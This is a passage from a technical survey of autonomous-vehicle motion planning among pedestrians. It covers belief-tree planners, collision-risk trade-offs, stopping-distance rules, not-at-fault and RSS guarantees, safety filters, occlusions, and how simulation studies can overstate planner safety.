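Hi-Drive is slow, however. *Vec-QMDP* reports that it took 503 milliseconds per decision with 64 scenarios on the team's own computer, roughly the interval between paths on the 2015 golf cart. *Vec-QMDP* keeps the two levels and saves time at both. At the lower level, testing 64 candidate trajectories in 64 scenarios would take 4,096 simulations. *Vec-QMDP* divides both the candidates and the scenarios into eight groups of eight and tests each candidate only within its own group, which takes 512. A danger that appears in just one scenario can therefore lower the scores of only eight candidates,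 so it is important to over-sample dangerous behaviour first.

Both planners depend on a street layout. Hi-Drive's manoeuvres refer to lanes, and Vec-QMDP's three reference paths are options such as the current lane and the one beside it. A plaza has no lanes, so some other component, perhaps hybrid A*, would have to propose several paths before the belief tree could choose between them.

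## Safe speed limits and what can be guaranteed

Even when path and speed are planned separately, the reward in a belief-tree planner determines how much danger the vehicle may accept. A heavy penalty discourages collisions, but the planner will still risk one if doing so gives a higher expected reward.

### The price of a collision

The scooter model of Luo and colleagues gives the exchange rate. A collision at the top speed of 1 m/s has a penalty of 1,500, and a stationary vehicle loses 1 point per step. The team does not state its discount factor. With an assumed factor of 0.95, a vehicle that waits for ever loses

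$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20$$

Suppose the vehicle can either wait for ever behind a crowd that never clears, or drive on with a probability $p$ of hitting someone immediately and an open path after that. Driving on has an expected penalty of about $1{,}500p$ and waiting has a penalty of 20, so the planner chooses to drive on whenever $p$ is below 20/1,500, or about 1.3 per cent. A vehicle that took a 1.3 per cent risk 100 times would have a 73 per cent chance of hitting at least one person.

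The planner accepts less collision risk to avoid a shorter wait. Ten seconds at a standstill, or 30 steps, has a penalty of 15.7, which justifies a risk of about 1 per cent. The discount factor matters as much as the collision penalty. With 0.99 instead of 0.95, waiting forever would have a penalty of 100 points and the acceptable risk would rise to 6.7 per cent. In most encounters the planner chooses an option with a smaller penalty, such as slowing down for a second to observe. The acceptable risk determines its decision when waiting brings no new information.

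In theory, a larger collision penalty lowers the risk the planner will accept. Lowering it to one in a million would take a penalty of 20 million. But 500 random scenarios would almost never include such a rare collision, and whenever one did appear, the planner would give up almost any amount of progress to avoid it. Sampling dangerous scenarios more often, as IS-DESPOT does, improves the estimate, but the planner still trades collision risk against progress.

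### Limits instead of prices

A constrained POMDP takes safety out of the trade. The planner still maximises its reward for progress and comfort, but only among policies that keep a separate safety cost below a limit $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi V_\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \beta$$

If $C$ is 1 at every step in which the vehicle is too close to someone and 0 otherwise, no saving in time can justify exceeding $\beta$. Researchers want such a limit because, as *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) explains, online planners that maximise expected reward are hard to apply where failures are rare but catastrophic.

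A limit on expected cost, such as the expected number of violations, differs from a chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 per cent of scenarios, and the vehicle then stays too close for five time steps, each counted as a violation. The probability of a violation is 0.01, but the expected number of violations is 0.05. A limit of 0.02 would therefore allow the plan if applied to the probability but forbid it if applied to the expected number. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the expected number as a substitute for the probability. This is safe because the expected number is never smaller than the probability, but it can rule out acceptable plans.

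Most proofs for constrained POMDPs assume that the planner knows the model. In that case, according to *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), algorithms can find a nearly optimal policy within the limits in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. This helps little on a plaza, where even six people make the model far too large. The paper addresses the harder case in which the vehicle has to learn the model as it goes. Its method shortens the vehicle's memory to a window of recent observations, and the paper acknowledges that a policy within the limits of this simplified model may break them in the real one.

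Predictive controllers for crowds use a simpler version. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) requires the probability of touching anyone to stay below a threshold at each time step, but the risk over the whole plan can be much higher. If a plan has 20 steps with a 1 per cent risk at each, the total risk is between 1 and 20 per cent, depending on whether the danger at each step comes from the same possible event. *U-OBCA* (2026), a planner for vehicles, applies its limit separately to each obstacle at each step, so ten people at 1 per cent each could add up to 10 per cent at a single step.

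Combining the risks from several people requires an assumption about how their movements are related. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets one risk limit for all obstacles together at each step, and treats their movements as independent given the predictor's forecast. This assumption overstates the danger from friends who walk together. It understates the danger when one of two people will give way to the other at a gap, so that exactly one comes out in front of the vehicle. If each is equally likely to come out, the true probability that someone does is 1, but the estimate assuming independence is 0.75.

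Computing the collision probability exactly is also too slow to do for every trajectory a controller considers, as *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) points out. The usual remedy is to assume that prediction errors follow a normal distribution and to turn the probability into a distance. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the formula for a robot and a pedestrian. If the predicted position has a standard deviation $\sigma$ in the direction of the robot, a risk of at most $\delta$ requires an extra margin of

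$$c = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-2\delta)$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function that engineers look up in a table. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 metres, a 1 per cent limit needs a margin of 0.70 metres and a limit of one in a million needs only 1.43. Doubling the margin seems to buy a ten-thousandfold improvement, but this depends entirely on the shape of the normal curve. A person who suddenly turns round to catch a bus is far more common than that curve allows.

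*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* identifies a further problem with handling progress and safety in a single tree search. The vehicle needs to make safety decisions many times a second, but planning for good progress requires looking far ahead in coarse time steps. The vehicle may have to decide whether to brake within a tenth of a second, long before a deep search finishes.

### The stopping rule

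The oldest safety rule for a vehicle needs no probabilities at all: drive no faster than allows a stop in the free space ahead. A vehicle at speed $v$ travels $vt$ during the delay $t$ before the brakes act, and then $v^2/(2a)$ while it brakes at a rate $a$. It stops within a free distance $d$ if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Multiplying by $2a$ gives the quadratic $v^2 + 2atv - 2ad \le 0$, and its positive root is the highest safe speed:

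$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

The golf cart of Bai and colleagues had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and triggered its emergency brake when someone came within 0.5 metres. They report neither the braking rate nor the delay, so it is unclear whether the cart could stop in that distance. If it braked at an assumed 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, it could stop in time from at most 1.46 m/s, just below its top speed. If the brake had to wait a third of a second for the next planning cycle, the limit would fall to 1.0 m/s, and the cart would need 0.875 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. At the 0.5 m/s² that the planner uses for ordinary slowing, the limit would be about 0.7 m/s even with no delay.

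These figures assume that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the cart at 1.2 m/s covers part of the distance in the time $t + v/a$ that the cart takes to stop.

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed, person standing still | Highest safe speed, person walking towards the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.46 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.33 s | 1.00 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

The emergency brake can therefore reduce the force of a collision but can't be relied on to prevent one, so the speed planner has to keep the cart slow enough long before anyone is half a metre away.

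### Never at fault

No speed limit can stop other people from running into the vehicle, so researchers who want a proof often prove something narrower than a guarantee of no collisions. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) consider a robot at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving.

One planner computes, before the robot sets off, every place the robot could occupy while following each of a family of short trajectories, allowing for its errors in following them. Every trajectory ends with the robot braking to a stop. As the robot drives, the planner discards each trajectory whose occupied space overlaps an obstacle's predicted position and picks the best of the rest. If it finds none within half a second, the robot carries out the braking at the end of its previous trajectory, which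 the planner has already checked. The robot therefore always has a safe stop available, and by induction it is never at fault.

Vaskov and colleagues' proof requires a limit on how fast obstacles move and a sensor with enough range. By their formula, the small electric vehicle they tested, which has a top speed of 5 m/s, needs a sensor range of at least 17.5 metres when obstacles move at up to 1.5 m/s. The proof also requires predictions that contain every obstacle at every moment. The researchers leave making these predictions to others, and this is the difficult part with pedestrians.

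In 1,000 simulated runs per robot, the planner had no at-fault collisions. A rival planner, which searches a grid of ready-made trajectories, had them in 7.6 per cent of runs with a Segway and 17.2 per cent with the electric vehicle. The size of that gap means little, because the team widened the rival's safety margin only until its collision rate fell below 10 per cent for the Segway and 20 per cent for the electric vehicle. The absence of at-fault collisions is more informative, but the simulated obstacles were boxes moving at constant speed and the robot always knew its own position exactly. The guarantee also made the electric vehicle slower. In runs that both planners completed, it averaged 2.18 m/s with the guarantee and 2.87 m/s with the rival planner. With the guarantee, it failed to reach the goal in 9.3 per cent of runs. The trials with real robots used virtual obstacles rather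 than people.

Vaskov and colleagues concede that a robot could satisfy their definition by never moving. A more serious weakness is that the definition lets a robot stop where others can no longer avoid it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note this problem in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, where they call the same property passive safety. For example, a cyclist who is riding at 4 m/s, needs a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² takes 6.7 metres to stop. A vehicle that pulls out and stops 2 metres ahead satisfies the definition even though the cyclist hits it.

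Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. This requires a known maximum for others' reaction time and a known minimum for how hard they can brake, but nobody knows the maximum reaction time of a pedestrian looking at a phone. The proofs, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera, cover every possible run of the model, including runs with bounded sensor errors. The team acknowledges that the proofs cannot show whether the model is realistic, and suggests monitors that check this while the robot drives.

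Later planners have loosened or tightened the definition. *RADIUS* (2023) allows a moving vehicle a chosen maximum risk of collision over the whole planning horizon, which is stricter than applying the same limit to each step. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) keeps the simple definition but notes that stopping may be unsafe, and mentions a stricter version in which surrounding vehicles must also have time to stop.

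Gupta and colleagues' reward function follows this definition of safety by giving no penalty when the vehicle is at rest, but it does not guarantee safety. It penalises the vehicle for coming within 1 metre of a person while moving, but the planner can still choose to do this if the expected benefits outweigh the penalty.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an attempt to define a careful driver's duties to others. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, formalised five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

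For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, $a_{\min}$ its minimum braking rate once it responds, and $a_{\max}$ the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If the object ahead is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping rule. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has time $\rho$ to respond. It must then brake at $a_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and may not set off from a standstill before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying these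 rules never hits the one in front, as long as the car in front does not brake harder than $a_{\max}$ or reverse.

The guarantee depends on the parameters assumed in the proof. Suppose one car follows another, both at 10 m/s, and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 14.1 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 20.4 metres. Assuming harder braking by the front car covers more of what could happen but makes traffic slower, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameters.

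"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), favors a proof of safety over evidence from driving because serious accidents are too rare for test driving to measure. It starts from a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours, sets a target a thousand times lower, and calculates that demonstrating this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, repeated after every software change. This calculation is a reason not to rely on mileage alone, but it is not evidence that cars following RSS crash less.

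RSS suits a plaza less well than a road because it defines safe distances along and across lanes, and its right-of-way rule offers little guidance where nobody has priority. The model also covers pedestrians and blocked views, but its assumptions are harder to defend there, since a pedestrian can reverse direction in a single step. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) also objects to how RSS assigns blame, because a driver who departs from the prescribed response may help other road users. It proposes measuring responsibility by how much one road user's movement reduces the actions available to others. By that measure, even a stationary vehicle could bear some responsibility if it had stopped across someone's path.

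### Filters that override a planner

A safety filter replaces the planner's next action only when that action would make a safe stop impossible. The stopping rule can serve as such a filter. Suppose the golf cart is travelling at 1.2 m/s, a person is standing 1 metre ahead, the delay is a third of a second and the braking rate is 3 m/s². If the cart holds its speed for one more step, it will have 0.60 metres left and need 0.64 to stop, so the filter rejects that action. It also rejects accelerating, which would leave less distance and require more. If the cart slows at 0.5 m/s², it will have 0.63 metres left and need 0.52, so the filter allows only this one of the three ordinary actions.

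This arrangement addresses the objection to combining safety and progress in one search, because the filter can run many times a second while the planner looks 30 seconds ahead. But if the planner's simulations leave out the filter, its plans will rely on actions that the filter blocks, and the ride becomes jerky.

For two moving vehicles, the filter requires the set of all states from which the other driver could force a collision. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) computes this set by treating the other driver as a pursuer. Allowing the pursuer any action would make the filter intervene far too often, so the method sorts drivers' behaviour into six modes, such as turning left, and assumes that the pursuer does only what fits the predicted mode. The vehicle looks up the set for that mode in a table. In simulations with two cars, the method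 kept them safe and interfered little with normal driving. It intervenes less because it relies on the prediction, so its protection is weakest when a driver does something the prediction excluded.

*Dispersive Forward Tree Search for Optimal Control* (2026) builds a similar check into a tree search. The planner commits to a stretch of trajectory only if each point on it is at least $r + v_{\max}(t - t_0)$ from every obstacle's present position, where $r$ is the collision distance, $v_{\max}$ is the obstacle's top speed and $t - t_0$ is the time from commitment until the vehicle reaches that point. The obstacle can move at most $v_{\max}(t - t_0)$ in that time, so the vehicle stays at least $r$ away from it. The proof assumes that the planner knows positions exactly and that the vehicle follows its trajectory exactly.

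If pedestrians might run at 3 m/s, the forbidden circle around each of them grows by 1.5 metres in half a second. The Singapore scooter drove among nearly one person per square metre. At that density the circles cover the whole plaza, so even a stationary vehicle lies inside them. This is partly why some definitions of safety treat a stationary vehicle as never at fault.

### Widening predictions when people depart from the model

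A planner can also account for the possibility that its pedestrian model is wrong about a particular person. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning* estimates this uncertainty with a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same task. When the networks' predictions differ more, the predicted position spreads out and the margin $c$ grows. *U-OBCA* guards against errors in the estimated probability distribution by requiring its limit to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the estimate. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution, but someone has to choose the distance.

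The belief update for intentions can do the same for one person at a time. Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.95 to a pedestrian following the model, with errors of 0.15 metres per step, and 0.05 to the pedestrian not following it, with errors of 0.6 metres. A 1 per cent limit then needs a margin of about 0.5 metres. If the pedestrian's next step misses the prediction by 0.5 metres, the probability that the pedestrian is not following the model rises to 0.71 and the margin to 1.3 metres. Three steps that each miss by 0.1 metres bring that probability back down to about 0.07.

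Widening the prediction after a pedestrian takes a surprising step would account for someone whose destination is missing from the model's list, which ordinary smoothing cannot do. Because the prediction widens only after that step, the vehicle must already be slow enough to avoid a collision during it. Widening also reduces free space, as Vaskov and colleagues note, and in a dense crowd a few people moving unexpectedly could stop the vehicle.

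### People hidden behind obstacles

Even the widest prediction of pedestrian movement leaves out pedestrians the vehicle hasn't seen. The cautious solution is to assume that a hidden area contains a pedestrian. Vaskov and colleagues suggest treating the area as an obstacle that can spread in any direction at a pedestrian's top speed.

The speed this implies is easy to work out. Suppose the vehicle is passing a parked van with a side gap $g$ between them, and someone steps out from behind the van at speed $w$. The person reaches the vehicle's path after $g/w$ seconds. The vehicle needs $t + v/a$ seconds to stop, so it will be at rest in time if

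$$v \le a\left(\frac{g}{w} - t\right)$$

Further back, where the vehicle can still stop before the corner of the van, the stopping rule sets the limit. With braking at 3 m/s² and a delay of a third of a second, these are the highest speeds alongside the van:

| Side gap | Person walking at 1.2 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | None |
| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | None |
| 2 m | 4.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

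With a gap of 1 metre, the golf cart could pass at its top speed if everyone nearby were walking, but no speed is low enough to be safe around a running child. Cutting the delay to 0.1 seconds would allow 0.7 m/s. Moving another metre to the side would allow 1.0 m/s even with the longer delay, but a planner that searches only over speed cannot choose to move sideways.

A planner that always assumes a pedestrian will step out makes the vehicle crawl past every parked van, so some planners give the imagined pedestrian a probability. A belief-tree planner that does this is again trading collision risk against delay. If the chance that someone steps out is 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty for passing at top speed under the 2018 reward is 1.5. The penalty for four steps at half speed is about 2, so the planner doesn't slow down.

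Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, instead limit the probability of a collision and enforce that limit with a filter. They simulated many approaches to a crossing hidden behind a parked truck, with pedestrians emerging at random times and walking at 1 m/s. For each position and speed of the car, this gave the probability of avoiding a collision for the next ten seconds. The filter looks up that probability as the car drives. If it is above the target, the car keeps its normal speed. If it is below, the filter picks the acceleration closest to normal that makes the probability rise again. The car slows down on the approach and, past a certain point, speeds up to get clear.

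Tests in CARLA compared the filter with methods including a worst-case brake, a predictive controller that assumes pedestrians move at their top speed, and a learned driving model called TransFuser. In one setting, the car started 120 metres away at 6 m/s and the target was 95 per cent.

| Method | Runs without a collision, out of 50 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability filter | 49 | 23.5 s |
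| Worst-case braking | 49 | 31.4 s |
| Planned stop at every crossing | 48 | 28.8 s |
| Predictive control with imagined pedestrians | 45 | 29.2 s |
| TransFuser | 35 | 19.1 s |
| Constant speed | 37 | 9.3 s |

In the test, the filter was as safe as worst-case braking and about a quarter faster. One collision in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, so the test can't confirm that the filter met its target. The targets were also very loose, since a car that hit someone at one in 20 hidden crossings would be far too dangerous for public roads. The filter also benefited from a table that came from the same distribution of pedestrians as the test.

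The predictive controller's method guarantees safety against the worst pedestrian behavior it considers, yet its car collided in five runs here and in nine of 50 in another setting. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the collisions to the controller's model of the car, which did not match how the simulated car braked.

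## What simulation experiments show

Researchers need experiments to find out which of two planners drives better through a crowd, because a stopping rule or a proof that a vehicle is never at fault doesn't show this. Controlled experiments are hard to run in a real plaza, where the crowd is different every time, so Bai and colleagues added a simulation study to their golf-cart runs. In a simulator, researchers can test each planner repeatedly with the same pedestrians starting from the same places. But they also have to choose how the simulated pedestrians move, and that can change the results as much as the choice of planner does.

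### A recorded crowd that cannot step aside

Bai and colleagues built a simulator from their map of the plaza and replayed the pedestrian movements they had recorded there. In more than 10,000 trials, they compared their belief-tree speed planner with its default policy, the reactive controller, and kept everything else the same. They counted a near miss whenever the vehicle came within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian while travelling faster than 1.0 m/s.

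The near-miss rate was 0.0043 for the belief-tree planner and 0.0192 for the reactive controller, a gap several times larger than the stated uncertainty. The belief-tree planner also reached its destination faster, in 38.6 seconds on average against 48.4, and its total speed change was about a fifth smaller. Driving more cautiously would have reduced near misses but lengthened trips, so the planner must have been choosing better moments to slow down. The plaza runs suggest that it did this by accounting for where people were heading, which a controller that looks only at distance ignores. The golf cart slowed down when several people were about to cross its path, but kept its speed when just as many were nearby and walking away from its path.

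The recorded pedestrians made this a fairer test than many later ones, because they swerved and slowed as real people do and the planner's own straight-line walking model did not generate their movements. They could not react to the vehicle, but Bai and colleagues considered this a minor problem because their planner neither models nor exploits such reactions. That is a good defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make the near-miss rates realistic. On a real plaza, some pedestrians would have stepped aside, and others might have stopped in front of the cart to look at it, which nobody in the recordings did. If the published rate is a share of trials, the belief-tree planner had a near miss about every two and a half hours of driving, and the reactive controller had one every 42 minutes.

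The definition of a near miss also affects the results. A cart brushing past someone's shoulder at 0.95 m/s does not count as one, so a planner that tends to slow to just under 1 m/s near people scores well however closely it passes them.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline was weak. The experiment shows that searching a belief tree improves on the simple rule from which the search starts, but it does not show an advantage over a predictive controller. They wrote that the gap between their method and faster, greedier ones still needed study.

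### Five planners among 150 simulated people

Luo and colleagues compared their planner with more alternatives and used a simulated crowd that responds to the vehicle. In their most realistic scenario, 150 pedestrians walked towards seven goals while the vehicle crossed the scene. Each planner had 300 runs, and a run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within six minutes.

| Planner | Successful runs, out of 300 | Collision rate | Average time | Speed changes per run |
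|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 300 | 0.033 | 71.4 s | 0 |
| Dynamic hybrid A* | 300 | 0.023 | 50.5 s | 36 |
| Reactive controller | 245 | 0 | 183.1 s | 129 |
| Belief tree, straight-line pedestrians | 273 | 0 | 105.2 s | 191 |
| Belief tree, PORCA pedestrians | 289 | 0 | 74.4 s | 158 |

Dynamic hybrid A* plans steering and speed together but assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity. It was by far the fastest planner, and it changed speed far less often than the belief-tree planners. The evidence against it is that it had seven collisions in 300 runs, while the PORCA planner had none. If the two planners were equally safe, the chance that dynamic hybrid A* would have all seven collisions is a little under 1 per cent, so the difference is probably real.

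The collision rates and times come only from successful runs, which makes planners that often fail to arrive look better than they are. Counting each unfinished run as 360 seconds, the minimum it lasted, raises the average time to about 85 seconds for the PORCA planner, 128 for the straight-line version and 216 for the reactive controller, without changing their order. The results omit any collisions in the PORCA planner's 11 unfinished runs.

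The constant-speed vehicle best shows how the simulated people behave. It ignored everyone and drove at the PORCA planner's average speed, yet it collided in only 10 of 300 runs, each lasting over a minute among 150 people. In another scenario, it drove 16 metres straight through a crowd of standing people at about 0.66 m/s and hit nobody in 247 of 300 runs. The simulated people prevented most collisions by making room for the vehicle. Real people also do this, but in this experiment the researchers decided how reliably the simulated people would.

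### How much a run of zeros can establish

Luo and colleagues write that their planner "guarantees safety", because it had no collisions. Suppose that a planner has a collision in a run with probability $p$ and that the runs are independent. The chance of completing $n$ runs without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. A cautious reader wants the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with that record, and the usual choice is the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

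$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists rely on it when a side effect never appears in a trial, because a drug may still cause a reaction that none of a few hundred patients had.

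For the PORCA planner's 289 successful runs, the limit is 1.03 per cent, or one collision in every 97 runs. Those runs add up to about six hours of simulated driving, so the result is compatible with a collision every two hours. Adding the 600 collision-free runs from the other two scenarios lowers the limit to about 0.3 per cent, but that figure applies only to the average over three very different scenes. Showing that a planner has fewer than one collision per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a collision, or about 145,000 runs of this length.

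*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, adds that trials sharing a set-up may not be independent and that the limit applies only to the conditions tested. Both cautions matter here because all 300 runs used one hand-built scene with one kind of pedestrian. A million more runs would give a very precise collision rate for that scene but would not reduce the uncertainty about the rate on a real plaza.

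### Testing a planner on its own pedestrian model

Luo and colleagues moved their simulated pedestrians with PORCA, the same motion model the winning planner uses to predict them. The planner still had to infer where each pedestrian was going. But when it predicted that pedestrians would make room for a vehicle edging forward, they did, because PORCA also controlled their movement.

The 31-second difference in average time between the PORCA planner and the straight-line planner shows how much a planner gains from having the correct model of the simulated crowd, not that PORCA is the correct model of real crowds. If the simulated people had walked in straight lines and ignored the vehicle, the straight-line planner would have had the correct model, and the PORCA planner would have edged forward on the false prediction that people would move aside. The study's only evidence about real pedestrians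 is the small prediction test on recorded trajectories.

More runs don't reveal errors in a planner's model if the same model also moves the simulated people. Suppose the planner goes ahead whenever its model puts the probability of a collision below 0.2 per cent, the threshold in the earlier worked example. In simulation, collisions will follow no more than 0.2 per cent of these decisions, whether the model is good or bad. If real people fail to make room ten times as often as the model predicts, the true figure could be close to 2 per cent.

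Such a test can still reveal problems with the search, such as programming errors, too few sampled scenarios or too little time per decision. Any of these would make a planner perform badly even with a perfect model.

Using somebody else's simulated pedestrians removes the circularity but not the gap between simulated and real people. Wang, Ebel and colleagues looked for ten documented crossing behaviours in their own simulated pedestrian. By their account, the walker built into the CARLA simulator shows three of them: hesitating at the kerb, abandoning a crossing, and crossing every lane in one go. It does not accept a smaller gap after a long wait, and it neither runs nor steps back when a car gets too close. They warn that a system developed with such pedestrians may respond dangerously to real ones.

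### Path-first against joint planning

Two studies from the University of Colorado Boulder compare path-first planning with joint planning. In 2022, Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg simulated a field 100 metres square with 100 to 400 pedestrians walking to its corners. They ran 100 trials for each setting and gave both planners the same starting positions and the same random disturbances. The team tested a vehicle that can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, and a car-like one that can reach 4 m/s. These are the averages for the field without obstacles:

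| Vehicle | People | Time, path-first | Time, joint | Sudden stops per run, path-first | Sudden stops per run, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 100 | 77.0 s | 64.0 s | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Any direction | 400 | 115.9 s | 90.0 s | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| Car-like | 100 | 53.6 s | 36.5 s | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Car-like | 400 | 110.4 s | 81.1 s | 3.98 | 3.54 |

Joint planning was faster in at least 91 of the 100 trials in every setting, including those with fixed obstacles. Its effect on sudden stops depended on the vehicle. In dense crowds, the vehicle that could move in any direction stopped suddenly more often with joint planning. With six small obstacles and 400 people, it did so 1.72 times per run, compared with 0.56 for the path-first planner. Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg attribute this to DESPOT, which performs poorly with many actions. They therefore gave the joint planner only eight headings,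 while the path-first planner's hybrid A* could choose among 36. With fewer headings, the joint planner had fewer ways to avoid a sudden stop. The car-like vehicle, for which hybrid A* had 19 headings, stopped suddenly less often with joint planning. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the vehicle type and top speed also changed.

Every run in the study was safe, meaning that no moving vehicle came within 1 metre of a pedestrian. This was almost entirely because the simulator's sudden brake stops the vehicle instantly. A real vehicle braking at 3 m/s² from 4 m/s travels 2.7 metres before it stops, even with no delay. The number of sudden stops is therefore a better measure of danger than the safety record, since the planner stopped suddenly only when it had no better option left.

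The 2026 study by Gupta, Aladum and colleagues does find a difference in safety. Its robot has to catch up with a moving person, as a delivery robot might follow a doctor between hospital wards, in a space 50 metres square with 50 to 200 other people. The study compared the joint planner with two path-first planners, one aiming at the person's present position and the other at a predicted meeting point. The team ran 500 trials for each planner and crowd size, again with matched crowds. A trial was a safe success if the robot reached the person without moving within 1 metre of anyone else.

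With 50 people, the three planners performed about equally. With 200, the joint planner succeeded safely in 97 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent for the path-first planner that predicted the meeting point and 44 per cent for the path-first planner that did not. Chance would shift these figures by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. The path-first planner that predicted the meeting point still caught the person in 96 per cent of trials, but in nearly a third of all trials it caught the person after coming too close to someone on the way.

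Gupta, Aladum and colleagues attribute the gap to how each search can respond when a group blocks the chosen path. A path-first search can only slow the robot down or stop it, but a joint search may find a way round. In a sparse crowd the path is usually clear, so the extra choices make little difference. The gap widens as the crowd thickens because the search meets blocked paths more often.

This result was not obvious beforehand, because having more actions to choose from also makes the search shallower. The joint planner had nine ordinary actions and a sudden brake, while the path-first planners had three and the brake. Over four steps, the joint planner therefore had 10,000 possible action sequences for each sampled future, and the path-first planners had 256. Each planner had half a second to search, so the path-first planners could look further ahead, but only along one path.

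Stopping may also explain some of the close passes. A stationary robot cannot commit a violation, but a robot that stops in a crowd has to set off again, often with somebody less than a metre away. In a second version of the experiment, the robot had to estimate the position of the person it was trying to reach. The joint planner spent less time standing still and braked suddenly less often than the path-first planners. It reached the person in about 98 seconds, compared with 114 and 132 for the other two.

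Several features of the test favoured joint planning. There were no fixed obstacles, so the joint planner's default policy could head straight for the target. With walls and pillars, it would need to find routes around them, which the team leaves for future work. Hybrid A* planned at an assumed speed of 0.5 m/s although the robot could drive at 2 m/s, so it mistimed predicted meetings with pedestrians whenever the robot went faster. The robot measured everyone's position without error, and the people walked to one of four corners on the planner's list, again matching its own pedestrian model.

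The simulated pedestrians also ignored the robot, so none of them stepped aside when it could not steer away. A path-first planner would be at less of a disadvantage where pedestrians step around a slow or stationary vehicle, so the 31-point gap probably overstates the difference on a real plaza.

The crowds were also sparse. Two hundred people in that space is 0.08 per square metre, and the densest crowd in the 2022 study was half as dense. The Singapore scooter drove among nearly one person per square metre. In a crowd that dense, a joint search would often find no free space to turn into, and neither study shows whether it would still have an advantage.

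### Four planners at an intersection

A comparison of planners on streets shows how easily a small simulation study can mislead. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston, 2025) tested four planners at simulated crossroads without signals. Each planner had to choose whether a car should stop, yield or go, with up to three other vehicles present and pedestrians sometimes in the way. One planner followed fixed traffic rules, while the other three, QMDP, DESPOT and POMCP, handled uncertainty. POMCP is an older tree search that concentrates its simulations on the actions that have scored best so far. All four planners faced the same 60 scenarios, about a third of which the researchers made deliberately difficult by including drivers who ran stop signs and pedestrians who appeared suddenly.

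The rule-based planner avoided collisions in 37 of 60 scenarios (61.7 per cent), while QMDP and DESPOT each avoided them in 56 (93.3 per cent). The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it supports planning with uncertainty over fixed rules, at least the ones tested.

The results are not enough to rank the three planners that handle uncertainty. POMCP ran 150 simulations per decision to a depth of six steps, while DESPOT used only 32 scenarios to a depth of four, so any difference between them could come from the settings. The published collision-free rates for POMCP also conflict, at 98.9 per cent in the results table and about 97.5 per cent in the text. Neither rate is possible from a single run in each of 60 scenarios, because one collision gives 98.3 per cent and two give 96.7. The table also lists POMCP as meeting its time limit in 102.4 per cent of decisions. Tiwari and colleagues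 describe the results as preliminary.

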